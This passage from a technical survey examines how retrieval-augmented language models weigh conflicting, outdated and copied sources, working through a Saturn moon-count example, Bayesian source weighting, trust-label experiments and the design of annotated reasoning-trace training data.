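Much of GPT-4.1's shortfall came from breaking the rules rather than misreading documents. A grouping that omitted a document or used one twice scored zero, and only 76.3% of the model's groupings were valid. The valid ones must have averaged about 0.61. GPT-4.1 scored 0.45 for covering the different answers, close to the human score of 0.51. The human score was low partly because the test checked for particular keywords and could miss a correct answer that was worded differently. Both scored lower on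 the reasons, with GPT-4.1 at 0.16 and people at 0.28.

In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B each write short reports from conflicting passages on 100 controversial questions. They split the reports into separate claims and counted those that some passages supported and others contradicted. With a plain prompt, 51.3% of GPT-5.4 Mini's claims were of this kind. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and point out conflicts lowered the figure only to 50.2%, and they raised it for Qwen3-32B.

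Telling models about specific conflicts worked better than only telling them to consider the evidence carefully. Liu and colleagues had each model answer questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, then check its answer against ten search results and answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 84.9% to 89.0% when told about specific conflicts, and to 86.8% when only told to consider the evidence carefully. Three other models gained between 1 and 2.5 percentage points over their first answers when told about specific conflicts.

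None of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026, which probably do better. The results are better evidence of which parts of the task are difficult than of how often a current system fails.

### One answer or several

A model can avoid choosing between sources by attributing each answer, as in "according to document 1, 293; according to document 2, 274". This is accurate and well grounded, but it leaves the reader to work out which number is current, and the label "document 1" doesn't help a reader who can't see the documents.

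Attributing conflicting claims to their sources is useful when the response also dates them. Cattan and colleagues approve a response that says 279 people had visited the International Space Station as of March 2024, then gives older figures with their dates. They reject one that presents two totals as competing claims from different sources. When the evidence shows which answer is right, the response should give that answer first.

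Giving each answer with its source is most useful for real debates, such as the one about fasting and diabetes, where choosing a side would hide something the reader needs to know. The response should also make clear whether the answers conflict, because a list of two airports looks much like a list of two birthplaces of the hot dog, although only the birthplaces are in dispute. *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025) therefore scores the ability to give all the answers separately from the ability to identify which pairs conflict.

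Sometimes one qualified answer is better than either choice. When Liu and colleagues asked the search engine Perplexity whether everyone should get vaccinated, it replied that vaccination was strongly recommended for everyone. But some of its sources described exceptions. A better answer would recommend vaccination in general and mention exceptions such as severe allergies. That would agree with all the sources without presenting the exceptions as an opposing view.

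Automatic scores can discourage the right choice. Liu and colleagues suggest that their detailed instructions helped so little because attribution splits one balanced statement into several one-sided claims, each of which counts as conflicted. A second version of their score measures the share of relevant documents that contradict a claim, so lower is better. In the Saturn snippets, one document supports the correct number, "293", and three contradict it, for a score of 0.75. Two support the outdated "274" and two contradict it, for a score of 0.5. Using this score as a reward would therefore train the model to prefer the wrong number. The score suits the opinion questions in the experiment, but it treats all documents as equally reliable, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

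Yuan and colleagues warn that a model able to group viewpoints could simulate a balanced debate on a question that scientists have settled. A model therefore needs some grounds for treating both sides as worth considering before it presents them.

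## Deciding which source to believe

A trace has to include a reason for choosing one snippet over another. Five reasons are common, and they favor different snippets on the Saturn question.

| Ground | Count it favours | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Number of independent sources | None, after merging the copies | The sources share an origin or a cause of error |
| Authority | 293, from an official count | The institution's page is out of date, or the institution has an interest in the answer |
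| Recency | 293 | A new page repeats an old figure, or the question is about the past |
| Internal consistency | None | An outdated or invented page may never contradict itself |
| Fit with model memory | 274, for a model trained on text up to late 2025 | The world has changed since training |

Models already give weight to authority. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products, and attributed each fact to an invented source. Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. That ranking is a reasonable default, but it can't settle the Saturn question, because NASA's own pages disagree. Schuster and colleagues also warn that lobbyists can capture institutions, and that people from marginalised groups are sometimes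 more credible than the official view.

Recency depends on the date of the fact, which may differ from the date of the page. The Oman Observer's reprint is eleven days newer than the original article but contains no newer count. A trace should therefore give more weight to "as of June 2026" in the official snippet than to the date at the top of a page.

Internal consistency is the weakest of the five grounds. The German Aerospace Center's page contradicts itself but still gives the right number of moons. When a page contains an inconsistency, it is better to check its other statements than to discard them all.

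A model may know which source is better and still not follow it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, one with a better record of accuracy. They asked the models which source had the better record and, separately, which report to support. Then they swapped the records and measured how much the models' choices changed. They used similar comparisons to measure the effects of independent evidence, the time of the reported event and the order of the text.

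| Model | Identified the better record (%) | Effect of exchanging records | Effect of independence | Effect of event time | Effect of text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |

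Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified the source with the better record, yet swapping the sources' records didn't change its choices. Explicit rules can make models rely more on these records. When Zhang and colleagues added a principle for weighting evidence to a structured list of the facts, the records' effect on the models' choices grew by 39 and 47 percentage points in two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters.

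### Combining the grounds

Bayes' rule shows how to combine several pieces of evidence about two possible answers, A and B:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio 1 × likelihood ratio 2 × …

The prior odds are how much more likely A is than B before the model reads the snippets. A snippet's likelihood ratio is the probability of finding that text if A is true, divided by the probability of finding it if B is true. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the snippets are independent given the true answer, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely.

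This example assumes even prior odds between 274 and 293 and leaves out the other counts. For illustration, the two older pages, the news report and its copy, each favour 274 by 4 to 1, and the official page favours 293 by 10 to 1. Treating the older pages as independent gives them a combined ratio of 4 × 4 = 16, so the overall odds are 1.6 to 1 for 274. But the copy would give 274 whenever the original did, whatever the true count, so its ratio is 1 and it leaves the odds unchanged. The older pages then have a combined ratio of only 4, and the overall odds are 2.5 to 1 for 293.

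Many sources are neither fully independent nor copies of one another. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates exact weights for such cases. When single reports are right 65% of the time, three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.70 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 if the correlation is 0.6, and one if the reports are copies.

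The same method works for the Saturn pages. With two possible answers, a ratio of 4 means a page is right 80% of the time. If δ is the correlation between one page being right and the other being right, both are right with probability 0.64 + 0.16δ and both are wrong with probability 0.04 + 0.16δ. The pages' combined ratio is the first probability divided by the second.

| Correlation δ | Combined ratio for 274 | Probability of 293 |
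|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 38% |
| 0.3 | 7.8 | 56% |
| 0.6 | 5.4 | 65% |
| 1 | 4 | 71% |

A correlation of one sixth is enough to bring the two older pages level with the official one.

Sources can also be correlated when neither copied the other, as with the news report and the NASA page that gives 274. Even a ratio of 4 is too high for the news report, because the report is old and would give 274 whether the count had since stayed the same or risen to 293. A reader who notices the date should therefore move the report's ratio towards 1.

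When told how correlated the reports' errors were, two strong models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave agreeing reports almost exactly the right weight across 2,976 artificial problems. Telling them to count each source once made their answers worse when the errors were independent, because they followed the instruction and discarded good evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5, which had given agreeing reports too much weight, benefited from the instruction when the reports were copies but not when they were independent. A reasoning trace that merges every pair of related pages would also discard good evidence. Real snippets don't come with a stated correlation, and estimating it is harder than using it.

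### Recognizing shared origins

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, matched 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and left out the matching articles for many copies.

One experiment tested whether copies of a report persuade models, using false claims about invented people, which the models could not check from memory. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, with 14 billion, acceptance rose from 21% to 90%. A note explaining that the three reports were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to either model, but it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance from 76% to zero.

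Repetition can also override authority. Schuster and colleagues found that the models they tested switched from the government's version to a social media user's when the user's text appeared twice, even under the same username. When two usernames appeared above a single copy of the text, the models mostly kept to the government's version. Most of the effect therefore came from seeing the text again, not a second person agreeing with it.

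Researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer probabilities with repeated text as the original model gave without it. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%. The method involved no written reasoning.

A developer could also remove copies before the model sees them, but only if software can find them. In tests by Metales and colleagues, a text-matching program found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 articles that three language models had reworded. Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that no method can always identify copies from the reports alone, because independent observers can produce identical text. If two pages read "Saturn has 274 moons", the second author may have checked the official list or copied the first page. A credit line can show where the text came from, as it does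 in the Oman Observer.

Whether two sources are independent also depends on the claim. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) points out that two articles may use the same measurement for one claim and separate evidence for another. In medicine, a second paper from the same trial can add useful detail, but it doesn't count as a second trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tests models on this distinction. Zhao and colleagues, who train reward models to check for independence, count separate first-hand reporting of the same event as independent.

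Models can learn to take a report's origin into account if it is known. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small models on synthetic reports and told them which reports repeated earlier ones. They trained the models to match the exact Bayesian answer, with extra penalties if a repeated report changed the model's estimate or new evidence changed it by the wrong amount. Compared with training on the Bayesian answer alone, these penalties cut the error in responding to new evidence by 41–44% and the drift after eight repetitions by 89–91%. The experiment didn't teach the models to detect copying when the origins weren't stated.

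### Using memory without being ruled by it

A reasoning trace should count the model's memory only once, as part of the prior odds. If the model learned the figure 274 from coverage of the March 2025 announcement, its memory and the news report have the same origin. Treating them as independent evidence is the same mistake as counting the reprint as a separate source.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much weight models keep on their earlier beliefs when outside evidence arrives. They describe the result as

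final log odds = w × prior log odds + effect of the evidence.

Bayes' rule requires w = 1, but on arithmetic questions, nine models had values between 0.20 and 0.65. At w = 0.4, a memory that favoured 274 by 4 to 1 would count as odds of only 4^0.4, or about 1.7 to 1.

The models gave too little weight to their memories, but they accepted an outside answer more readily if they had already found it plausible. Evidence is therefore especially likely to mislead a model when it contains mistakes the model typically makes. For example, 4 × 28 + 15 is 127, and a model prone to answering 137 is likely to trust a faulty calculator that gives 137. Checking the answer may not help. On some logic problems, models adopted 93–100% of the outside answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to judge them.

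Models can also follow a wrong context even when it contradicts what they know. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) call this context compliance in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*. When they inserted common misconceptions into the context, ordinary retrieval-augmented generation answered only 15.0% of questions correctly. They designed this test as a worst case rather than a sample of ordinary searches.

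In a broader test, the researchers altered the context of 2,250 questions and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Flash. It answered 63.0% correctly with a plain prompt, and 73.5% when told to override the context if it conflicted with established facts. A five-step prompt raised this to 78.1% by having the model write down the context's answer and its own, compare them, find the disputed premise and resolve it. The extra steps helped with swapped names and logical contradictions, but made no clear difference with changed dates. Without any context, the model scored 44.7%, so relying on memory alone was worse than reading the altered text.

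### Why a measure of disagreement needs a prior

Some systems estimate how much to rely on the context by measuring how much it changes the model's answer. AdaCAD compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the context, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The more they differ, the more strongly AdaCAD shifts the answer towards the context.

Pham and Tran (2026) argue in *Don't Pick a Winner* that the divergence between the probabilities a model gets from context and from memory cannot show which source to believe. The divergence is symmetric, so swapping the two sets of probabilities gives the same number. It measures how strongly context and memory disagree, but not which one is wrong. In Bayesian terms, if any given divergence is equally likely whether the context or the memory is right, the likelihood ratio is 1. The posterior odds then equal the prior odds, so the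 system has to know how often its contexts are right to choose between the two.

The condition in that argument matters because symmetry alone doesn't guarantee a ratio of 1. Suppose a model assigns 293 a probability of 95% after reading the context. If it assigned 274 a probability of 95% from memory, the divergence is 0.71 bits. If it assigned 274 only 60%, the divergence is 0.28 bits. If the model's high-probability answers are usually right, a high divergence is evidence for the answer from memory.

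Pham and Tran therefore tested the condition on GRACE, a benchmark that keeps each question fixed and changes only the context. With wrong contexts and Llama 3.1 8B, AdaCAD's weight averaged 0.375 when the model knew the answer and 0.367 when it didn't, a difference within the margin of error. This supports the condition but doesn't fully establish it, because both averages come from wrong contexts, whereas the odds compare conflicts in which the context is right with conflicts in which memory is right. The practical harm is clearer, since on questions that the model could answer alone, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer for 69.7% of the wrong contexts, compared with 19.9% for a plain prompt.

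The performance of fixed rules also supports using a prior. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, always following the context scores 2π − 1 on average, where π is the share of contexts that are right. Always following a memory that is right 60% of the time scores 0.2. Following the context is better only when π is above 0.6, so a system that knows π can choose the better rule.

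Pham and Tran built a system that does this more finely. It estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right, then adjusts the candidates taken from the context:

new log odds = old log odds + log odds of π − log odds of the share in training.

If a quarter of the contexts were right in training but three quarters are right in use, adjusting for the change raises a candidate's probability from 50% to 90%. On GRACE, with a Qwen3.5 model, the system's percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones was 45.3, compared with 29.4 for the best rival.

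Results elsewhere were mixed. On ClashEval, where 89% of the questions came with an altered document, the Llama version scored 25.6 points higher than TCR, which feeds trained signals of conflict to the model (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Seeing through the Conflict*). But a method that ignored the documents did better than both. The system's estimates were also far too confident, averaging 49% for answers that were right 18% of the time. On questions about housing law, which the Qwen model mostly got wrong from memory, the system scored 2.0, compared with 11.4 for a plain prompt.

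A Bayesian decision needs a prior, but the prior matters less when the other evidence is strong. On the Saturn question, the dates and the credit line can outweigh any moderate prior. Using a single π for a whole system is also crude, because a search engine may be reliable about astronomy but unreliable about health myths.

### Exchanging the trust labels

Some fact-checking systems attach a label such as HIGH or LOW trust to each source. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) propose that the text of the evidence should decide the verdict, and that the labels should affect only the model's confidence and whether it asks for more evidence.

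The TrustSwap test exchanges the HIGH and LOW labels without changing any text or source name. The model classifies the evidence as supporting a claim, refuting it or insufficient, and outputs its confidence and whether another search is needed. The test uses 1,584 claims from three datasets, 984 of them real-world claims from AVeriTeC. A changed verdict counts as a flip if the model was at least 70% confident before or after the exchange.

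Confidence and search requests moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons each, but verdicts changed as well. These are the percentages for Qwen3 models on AVeriTeC:

| Model and training | All flips | Between "supports" and "refutes" | To or from "insufficient" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untuned | 7.6 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| 4B, GRPO | 8.9 | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| 4B, GRPO with swapped pairs | 7.8 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
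| 8B, untuned | 10.5 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 8B, GRPO | 15.0 | 2.6 | 12.5 |
| 8B, GRPO with swapped pairs | 14.7 | 3.0 | 11.7 |

The GRPO reward covered correct verdicts, the right format and citing the evidence, but not trust. Training still raised the 8B model's flip rate from 10.5% to 15.0%. The whole increase came from abstentions, while outright reversals fell. The model also abstained more in general after training, on 26% of claims instead of 16%, which may account for part of the rise.

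A shortcut in the training data doesn't readily explain the extra abstentions. The correct verdict was "refutes" for every claim with a LOW source, so a model that learned this pattern should have produced more reversals.

Stating the rule in the prompt increased flips in 14 of 15 comparisons. For the 4B model after GRPO, flips rose from 8.9% to 20.0% on AVeriTeC, and abstentions made up 18.6 of the 20.0 points. The prompt also told the model to request more evidence instead of committing to a verdict when all the evidence came from LOW sources. Many of the abstentions may therefore show the model following that instruction instead of the rule, so the result is weak evidence that models can't follow the rule.

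The researchers then trained on pairs in which each claim appeared once with its original labels and once with the labels swapped. The correct verdict was the same in both versions. GRPO compared each output only with other outputs for the same version.

At 4B, this significantly reduced flips in four of six combinations of dataset and prompt, without lowering accuracy. It also helped when the researchers removed the labels, which the model had not seen in training. It reduced abstention flips but left the number of reversals unchanged. A reward for giving the same verdict on both versions did not reduce flips on AVeriTeC when used alone.

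Swapped pairs had no detectable effect on flips in the 8B model. This larger model trained for the same 25 steps at a quarter of the learning rate, so it may have had too little training for the method to work.

### When authority should decide

There are good reasons not to let labels affect the verdict. The labels may be wrong or outdated, and an attacker might change them. The model can also lower its confidence when a source is doubtful, without changing the verdict. The task was to judge whether the evidence supports a claim, which depends mostly on what the text means.

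A user who asks how many moons Saturn has wants the true number, so the reliability of each source is evidence. Suppose two undated snippets give 293 and 274, and only their reliability labels, HIGH and LOW, distinguish them. If HIGH sources are right 90% of the time and LOW sources 60%, their likelihood ratios are 9 and 1.5. When the 293 snippet is labeled HIGH, the odds are 6 to 1 for 293. If the labels are swapped, the odds are 6 to 1 for 274, so the answer should change. GPT-6 Sol made the equivalent change when Zhang and colleagues swapped the sources' records, but TrustSwap would count that change as a failure.

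This objection applies to only a small part of the AVeriTeC results, because just 85 of the 984 claims had both HIGH and LOW sources. Another 700 had HIGH sources and no LOW ones, so the exchange lowered all their HIGH labels together. Lower labels justify less confidence, and perhaps abstaining if a human will check the claim, but not switching from "supports" to "refutes". After GRPO, 74% of the 4B model's reversals were on such claims.

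The objection matters more for training. If the snippets carry dates, training on a swapped pair with 293 as the correct answer both times teaches the model to rely on the dates instead of the labels. If the text has no dates or other clues, the same training penalizes the model for using the labels, which are its only evidence. Developers should therefore leave pairs without clues out of the training set, or change the correct answer when they exchange the labels.

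## What a reasoning trace should contain and how training examples are made

After deciding how a model should weigh its sources, a developer chooses what the model should write in its reasoning trace. The trace can be a free-form paragraph or a form with fixed fields. A paragraph is more flexible, but software can check a form field by field.

### A form with three stages

*From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) divides the reasoning trace into three stages. In Stage 1, the model assesses each snippet separately. It gives a verdict (supports, partially supports or irrelevant) with a brief reason, states the snippet's key fact in one sentence, and rates the source's quality as high or low. In Stage 2, it compares the snippets and chooses one of the five conflict types from Cattan and colleagues. In Stage 3, it plans and writes an answer with citations,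 or gives the fixed refusal "CANNOT ANSWER, INSUFFICIENT EVIDENCE".

For each snippet that isn't irrelevant, the dataset also contains a quote of up to 50 words as evidence for the key fact. The model does not learn to write this quote.

Here is a complete output for the Saturn question, with the official count, the news report, its copy, the old article and the Jupiter snippet numbered d1 to d5:

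> Stage 1 – Evidence assessment
>
> - d1: supports – gives an official count with a date. Key fact: Saturn had 293 confirmed moons as of June 2026. Source quality: high.
> - d2: partially supports – gives a total from March 2025. Key fact: 128 new moons brought Saturn's total to 274. Source quality: high.
> - d3: partially supports – gives the same total in an article credited to the New York Times. Key fact: 128 new moons brought Saturn's total to 274. Source quality: low.
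> - d4: partially supports – gives a total from May 2023. Key fact: 62 new moons brought Saturn's total to 145. Source quality: low.
> - d5: irrelevant – counts Jupiter's moons. Key fact: none. Source quality: high.
>
> Stage 2 – Conflict assessment
>
> Conflict type: Conflict due to outdated information
>
> Reason: The totals of 145, 274 and 293 date from May 2023, March 2025 and June 2026.
>
> Evidence pattern: d3 reprints d2, so they count as one source. The count in d1 supersedes those in d2, d3 and d4.
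>
> Stage 3 – Answer plan
>
> Give the count from d1 with its date, then mention the older totals.
>
> Saturn had 293 confirmed moons as of June 2026 [d1]. Earlier reports gave 274 in March 2025 [d2] and 145 in May 2023 [d4].

The real format also has markers around the trace and at the end of the answer. Each reason in Stage 1 may use only the snippet it describes, so the fact that d3 copies d2 cannot appear before Stage 2.

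The source-quality labels are based on web addresses. Government sites and a few named news outlets, including the New York Times, are rated high, while blogs and miscellaneous sites are rated low. The Oman Observer is on neither list and probably counts as miscellaneous, so the same article would be rated high at one address and low at another.

### Why "partially supports" is needed

Suppose the question were "How many more moons does Saturn have than Jupiter?" The official count gives 293 for Saturn and the JPL snippet gives 115 for Jupiter, so the answer is 178, which appears in neither snippet. An annotator who could only choose between "useful" and "useless" might label both useless, and the model would learn to refuse a question it could have answered. Mishra and colleagues added "partially supports" to prevent such refusals.

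The label covers any snippet that is on topic but incomplete, hedged or limited to part of the question. It also keeps older evidence available for Stage 2. If the trace labeled the pages with 274 and 145 as irrelevant, only 293 would remain, and the model would report no conflict. Its answer could still be right, but a reader who had seen 274 elsewhere would get no explanation for the difference.

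The verdicts for those older counts depend on the annotators' instructions. Under the standard rule, a snippet supports an answer if it states one explicitly, so 274 and 145 could both get "supports", even though they are out of date. For their test set, Mishra and colleagues changed the rule so that older or contradictory evidence gets "partially supports", as in the trace above. A developer should use the same rule in training and testing, because otherwise the model would lose marks for verdicts it had learned correctly.

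The "partially supports" label makes it harder to decide whether to refuse. Under the instructions, the model should answer if any snippet supports an answer and refuse if all of them are irrelevant. If the best snippets only partially support an answer, the model has to judge whether together they are enough to answer.

Even the clear part of this rule has exceptions in the data. The test set contains 128 questions that call for a refusal, and human reviewers agreed on all of them, but the annotators marked 23 of the 640 snippets for those questions as "supports". Either those verdicts are wrong, or a snippet can state an answer without justifying the model in giving it.

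### Lighter designs

*Chain-of-Note* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler trace, with a short free-text note on each document and then the answer. The notes cover three cases. In the first, a document answers the question directly. In the second, the documents only provide context, which the model combines with what it already knows to work out an answer. In the third, the documents are irrelevant and the model doesn't know the answer either, so it replies "unknown".

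None of these notes is specifically for two documents that give different answers. Yu and colleagues expected note-taking to help with contradictions, but the format doesn't include a conflict type. It also lets the model use its memory, which Mishra and colleagues forbid. A Chain-of-Note model with the outdated number 274 in its memory could use it to fill a gap in the documents and still follow the format.

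*InstructRAG* (Wei, Chen and Meng, 2024) also removed the separate notes. Its model writes one explanation that identifies the useful documents and shows how they lead to the answer. For Saturn, it might write that one document gives the official count for June 2026, two repeat a total from 2025, one is older still and one is about Jupiter. This gives much of the same information as the three-stage trace in fewer words. But to check it, a person or another model would have to work out which verdict the explanation implies for each document.

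### Adding dates and evidence roots

The three-stage trace has no field for a date or an evidence root, although the Saturn answer depends on both. The model can include them in its reasons, as it does above, but the format does not require them.

A date field needs a precise definition. According to EarthSky's *More moons for Jupiter and Saturn! New totals here* (2026), the Minor Planet Center announced the 11 moons that brought the total to 285 on 16 March 2026. A Space Daily article published on 7 August gives 26 March, the date of the International Astronomical Union's announcement. Some of the moons have names beginning "S/2020" or "S/2023", after the year of the observations that led to their discovery. For a question about the current total, the field should record when the total was correct, such as "as of June 2026".

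An evidence-root field would show that the news report and its copy share an origin. A developer could also trace the figure 274 further back, perhaps to the University of British Columbia's release on the discovery, *Saturn still reigns supreme as moon king with 128 new moons* (UBC News, 2025). Finding the root can reveal later corrections. UBC News updated its release on 17 March 2025, after the Minor Planet Center linked 21 of the moons to earlier observations and changed the official discoverer. The Oman Observer published its reprint five days later, but the article it copied dates from 11 March and may not include the change.

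Both fields should allow "unknown". The JPL snippet has no date, and many copies have no credit line. If every field needed an entry, the model would learn to guess.

Each field makes a different check possible:

| Field | What a checker can test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Whether it matches an annotator's verdict | Whether the snippet is true |
| Key fact | Whether its names and numbers appear in the snippet | A more important fact in the same snippet |
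| Quote | Whether the exact words appear in the snippet | Context that changes their meaning |
| Source quality | Whether it fits the web address | Whether the page is right on this question |
| Conflict type | Whether the answer takes the required form | A wrong type with an answer to match |
| Date of the fact | Whether the answer uses the newest count | A change that no snippet mentions |
| Evidence root | Whether copies count as one source | Copies that do not name their source |
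| Citation | Whether the cited snippet supports the sentence | Better evidence that the answer ignores |

Software can do some of these checks alone, such as looking for a quote in a snippet, but others need a person or a model to judge what the text means. An extra field is most useful when it replaces a judgement with a simple comparison, as a date field does for Saturn.

### From a question to a training example

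Mishra and colleagues took questions with natural disagreements from CONFLICTS. That benchmark does not test refusal, so they took refusal examples from Trust-Align, a dataset for teaching models to cite and refuse. The rest were candidates they had collected for their test set but not used there. They checked that no question appeared in both the training and test sets.

Next, for each question they searched themselves, the researchers requested 20 results, kept up to ten pages and selected one passage from each page. The finished training and validation examples contain an average of seven snippets of about 231 words each.

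A committee of language models then labelled the material. For the Stage 1 verdicts, each annotator received the question and one snippet, with its web address and date. It was not told whether the question called for a refusal, so that could not influence the verdict. But an annotator given only one snippet can't detect that it is a copy or that another page has a newer count. Adding evidence roots would therefore require a separate step that gives annotators all the snippets together.

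The committee then voted on the conflict type and on whether the snippets could answer the question. Later, it voted separately on whether the final response should be a refusal. The votes on answerability and refusal can be inconsistent, so a developer should look for examples that the committee labeled answerable but assigned a refusal.

The researchers made the training text by putting the labels and explanations into the fixed format and adding the final response. Software checked that every label was allowed and that each snippet had its own entry. It could not check whether the labels were right, so people reviewed the conflict types and a sample of the verdicts.

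### How the committee votes

The committee chooses each label by a weighted vote:

v* = argmax over v of Σ wₘ · 1[yₘ = v].

Here yₘ is the label chosen by annotator m, and wₘ is that annotator's weight. The term 1[yₘ = v] is 1 if the annotator chose label v and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the weights of the annotators who chose each label and picks the label with the largest total. A fixed order of labels breaks ties.

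Suppose three annotators, with invented weights, assess the news report that gives 274:

| Annotator | Weight | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Supports | It states a total |
| B | 3 | Partially supports | The total dates from March 2025 |
| C | 2 | Partially supports | It gives the total without listing the moons |

"Partially supports" wins by 5 to 4. The key fact, quote and reason all come from B, who has the highest weight on the winning side. A has more weight than B, but A's reason supports the losing verdict.

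Taking the explanation from one annotator keeps its parts consistent. B and C chose the same verdict for different reasons, and C's quote might not mention March 2025, so combining it with B's reason could produce a trace whose evidence does not support its explanation. Using one annotator's explanation leaves A's objection out of the trace, but the dataset keeps every annotator's verdict, so a developer can find the close votes and have a person check them.

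The weights determine how much the committee adds to the strongest annotator's judgment. If annotators A, B and C had weights of 6, 3 and 2, A would win every disagreement, even when B and C agreed with each other. Mishra and colleagues do not give the weights, so it is unclear how often a majority overruled the strongest annotator.

Voting also helps less when annotators make the same mistakes. Three equally weighted annotators who are each right 80% of the time reach a correct majority 89.6% of the time if their errors are independent. If they always make the same errors, the figure stays at 80%. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their majority accuracy would probably fall between these two figures.

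### People and self-written traces

People could write the traces instead. They can look up where a page came from, and they are less likely to share a language model's errors. But at three minutes per snippet, one person would need about 330 hours to assess the 6,642 snippets in the training and validation data. Writing a one-sentence explanation per question, as in the dataset QACC, is quicker but doesn't produce a verdict on each snippet.

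A model can also write traces for its own training. Wei and colleagues gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model a question, the retrieved documents and the correct answer, then asked it to explain how the documents led to that answer. The same model later trained on those explanations. They also tried other ways of making them, with these scores (percentages) on two sets of questions:

| How the explanations were made | PopQA | ASQA |
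|---|---|---|
| 8B model, given the answer and documents | 66.2 | 47.6 |
| Same model, without the answer | 65.2 | 46.4 |
| Same model, without the documents | 64.5 | 45.2 |
| Template, without a model | 59.6 | 46.3 |
| 70B model, given the answer and documents | 67.0 | 49.1 |

The template called a document relevant if it contained the correct answer as text. In the Saturn example, it would accept a page about a crater 293 kilometres wide because the number matches. Using a larger model to write the explanations helped a little, and hiding the answer from it did little harm. Explanations written without the documents were nearly as useful as those written with them. Good results on these tests may therefore have depended more on knowing the answer than on assessing the sources carefully.

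Wei and colleagues checked the explanations by searching each one for the correct answer, which they found in 98% of cases where at least one relevant document contained it. A developer could discard the explanations that fail, but this is a weak filter when the model has already been given the answer, since an explanation that gives 293 as the answer because it is the largest number would pass.

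The filter is more useful if the model writing the trace has to find the answer itself, although it still lets some bad reasoning through. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at the Saturn question. It reaches the correct answer, 293, by comparing dates in 60 attempts and by picking the largest number in another ten. The other 30 attempts give wrong answers. The filter removes those 30, but ten of the 70 remaining traces, or 14%, teach the wrong rule.

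Giving the writer an answer also makes it hard to produce refusals. On PopQA, the retrieved documents contained the correct answer for only 68.7% of the questions. For many of the others, a model restricted to its sources should refuse, but a writer told to justify a known answer is encouraged to invent support for it.

A committee avoids some of these problems because its Stage 1 annotators do not know the expected outcome, but it costs more because several models have to assess every snippet. It would be cheaper to let one model write most of the traces and use people or a committee for the types of conflict it handles badly.

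### How reliable the labels are

Mishra and colleagues released 943 examples, 862 for training and 81 for validation. Of these, 649 have an answer and 294 call for a refusal. Two people reviewed the conflict type of every example:

| Conflict type | Released labels | Reviewers' first-pass labels |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 343 | 373 |
| Complementary information | 286 | 289 |
| Conflicting opinions | 158 | 120 |
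| Outdated information | 136 | 130 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 31 |

Misinformation is the most obvious gap. A model can hardly learn the many forms of false information from 20 examples, and the reviewers' counts suggest that the committee missed some cases. The data also contain few irrelevant snippets like the one about Jupiter, with only 756 of the 6,642 labelled that way.

The two reviewers agreed on the conflict type for 83.46% of the examples. At least one of them changed the committee's label on 171 examples, but the researchers used the review to estimate how reliable the labels were and left the released labels unchanged.

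Not all 171 are clear mistakes. One reviewer changed 142 labels and the other changed 48, so both rejected the committee's label on only 19 examples. The overall agreement figures imply that they chose the same replacement for 15 of these 19. A developer using the data could correct those 15 with some confidence and either drop the other 156 or have a third person review them.

Reviewers saw the committee's label before choosing their own, which probably made them more likely to accept it. The 83.46% figure may therefore overstate how often two people would agree if they labeled independently.

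The verdicts did better. Three reviewers checked 100 pairs of questions and snippets, and their majority matched the committee on 92. No reviewer changed "supports" to "irrelevant" or the reverse. These reviewers also saw the committee's work, and with a sample of 100, the true agreement rate could be roughly 85% to 96%.

Small error rates add up over a trace. If each verdict had a 92% chance of being right and the errors were independent, all seven verdicts in an average trace would be right only about 56% of the time. Real errors probably cluster in difficult examples, so more traces would be entirely correct. Either way, supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the wrong verdicts along with the right ones.

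The quotes are easier to check. For 82.6% of the documents in the training and validation data, the quote is an exact, continuous passage from the snippet. Including partial matches and quotes that join passages with an ellipsis raises this to 95.6%. A developer could find and repair the rest with software before training.

### Where the conflicts come from

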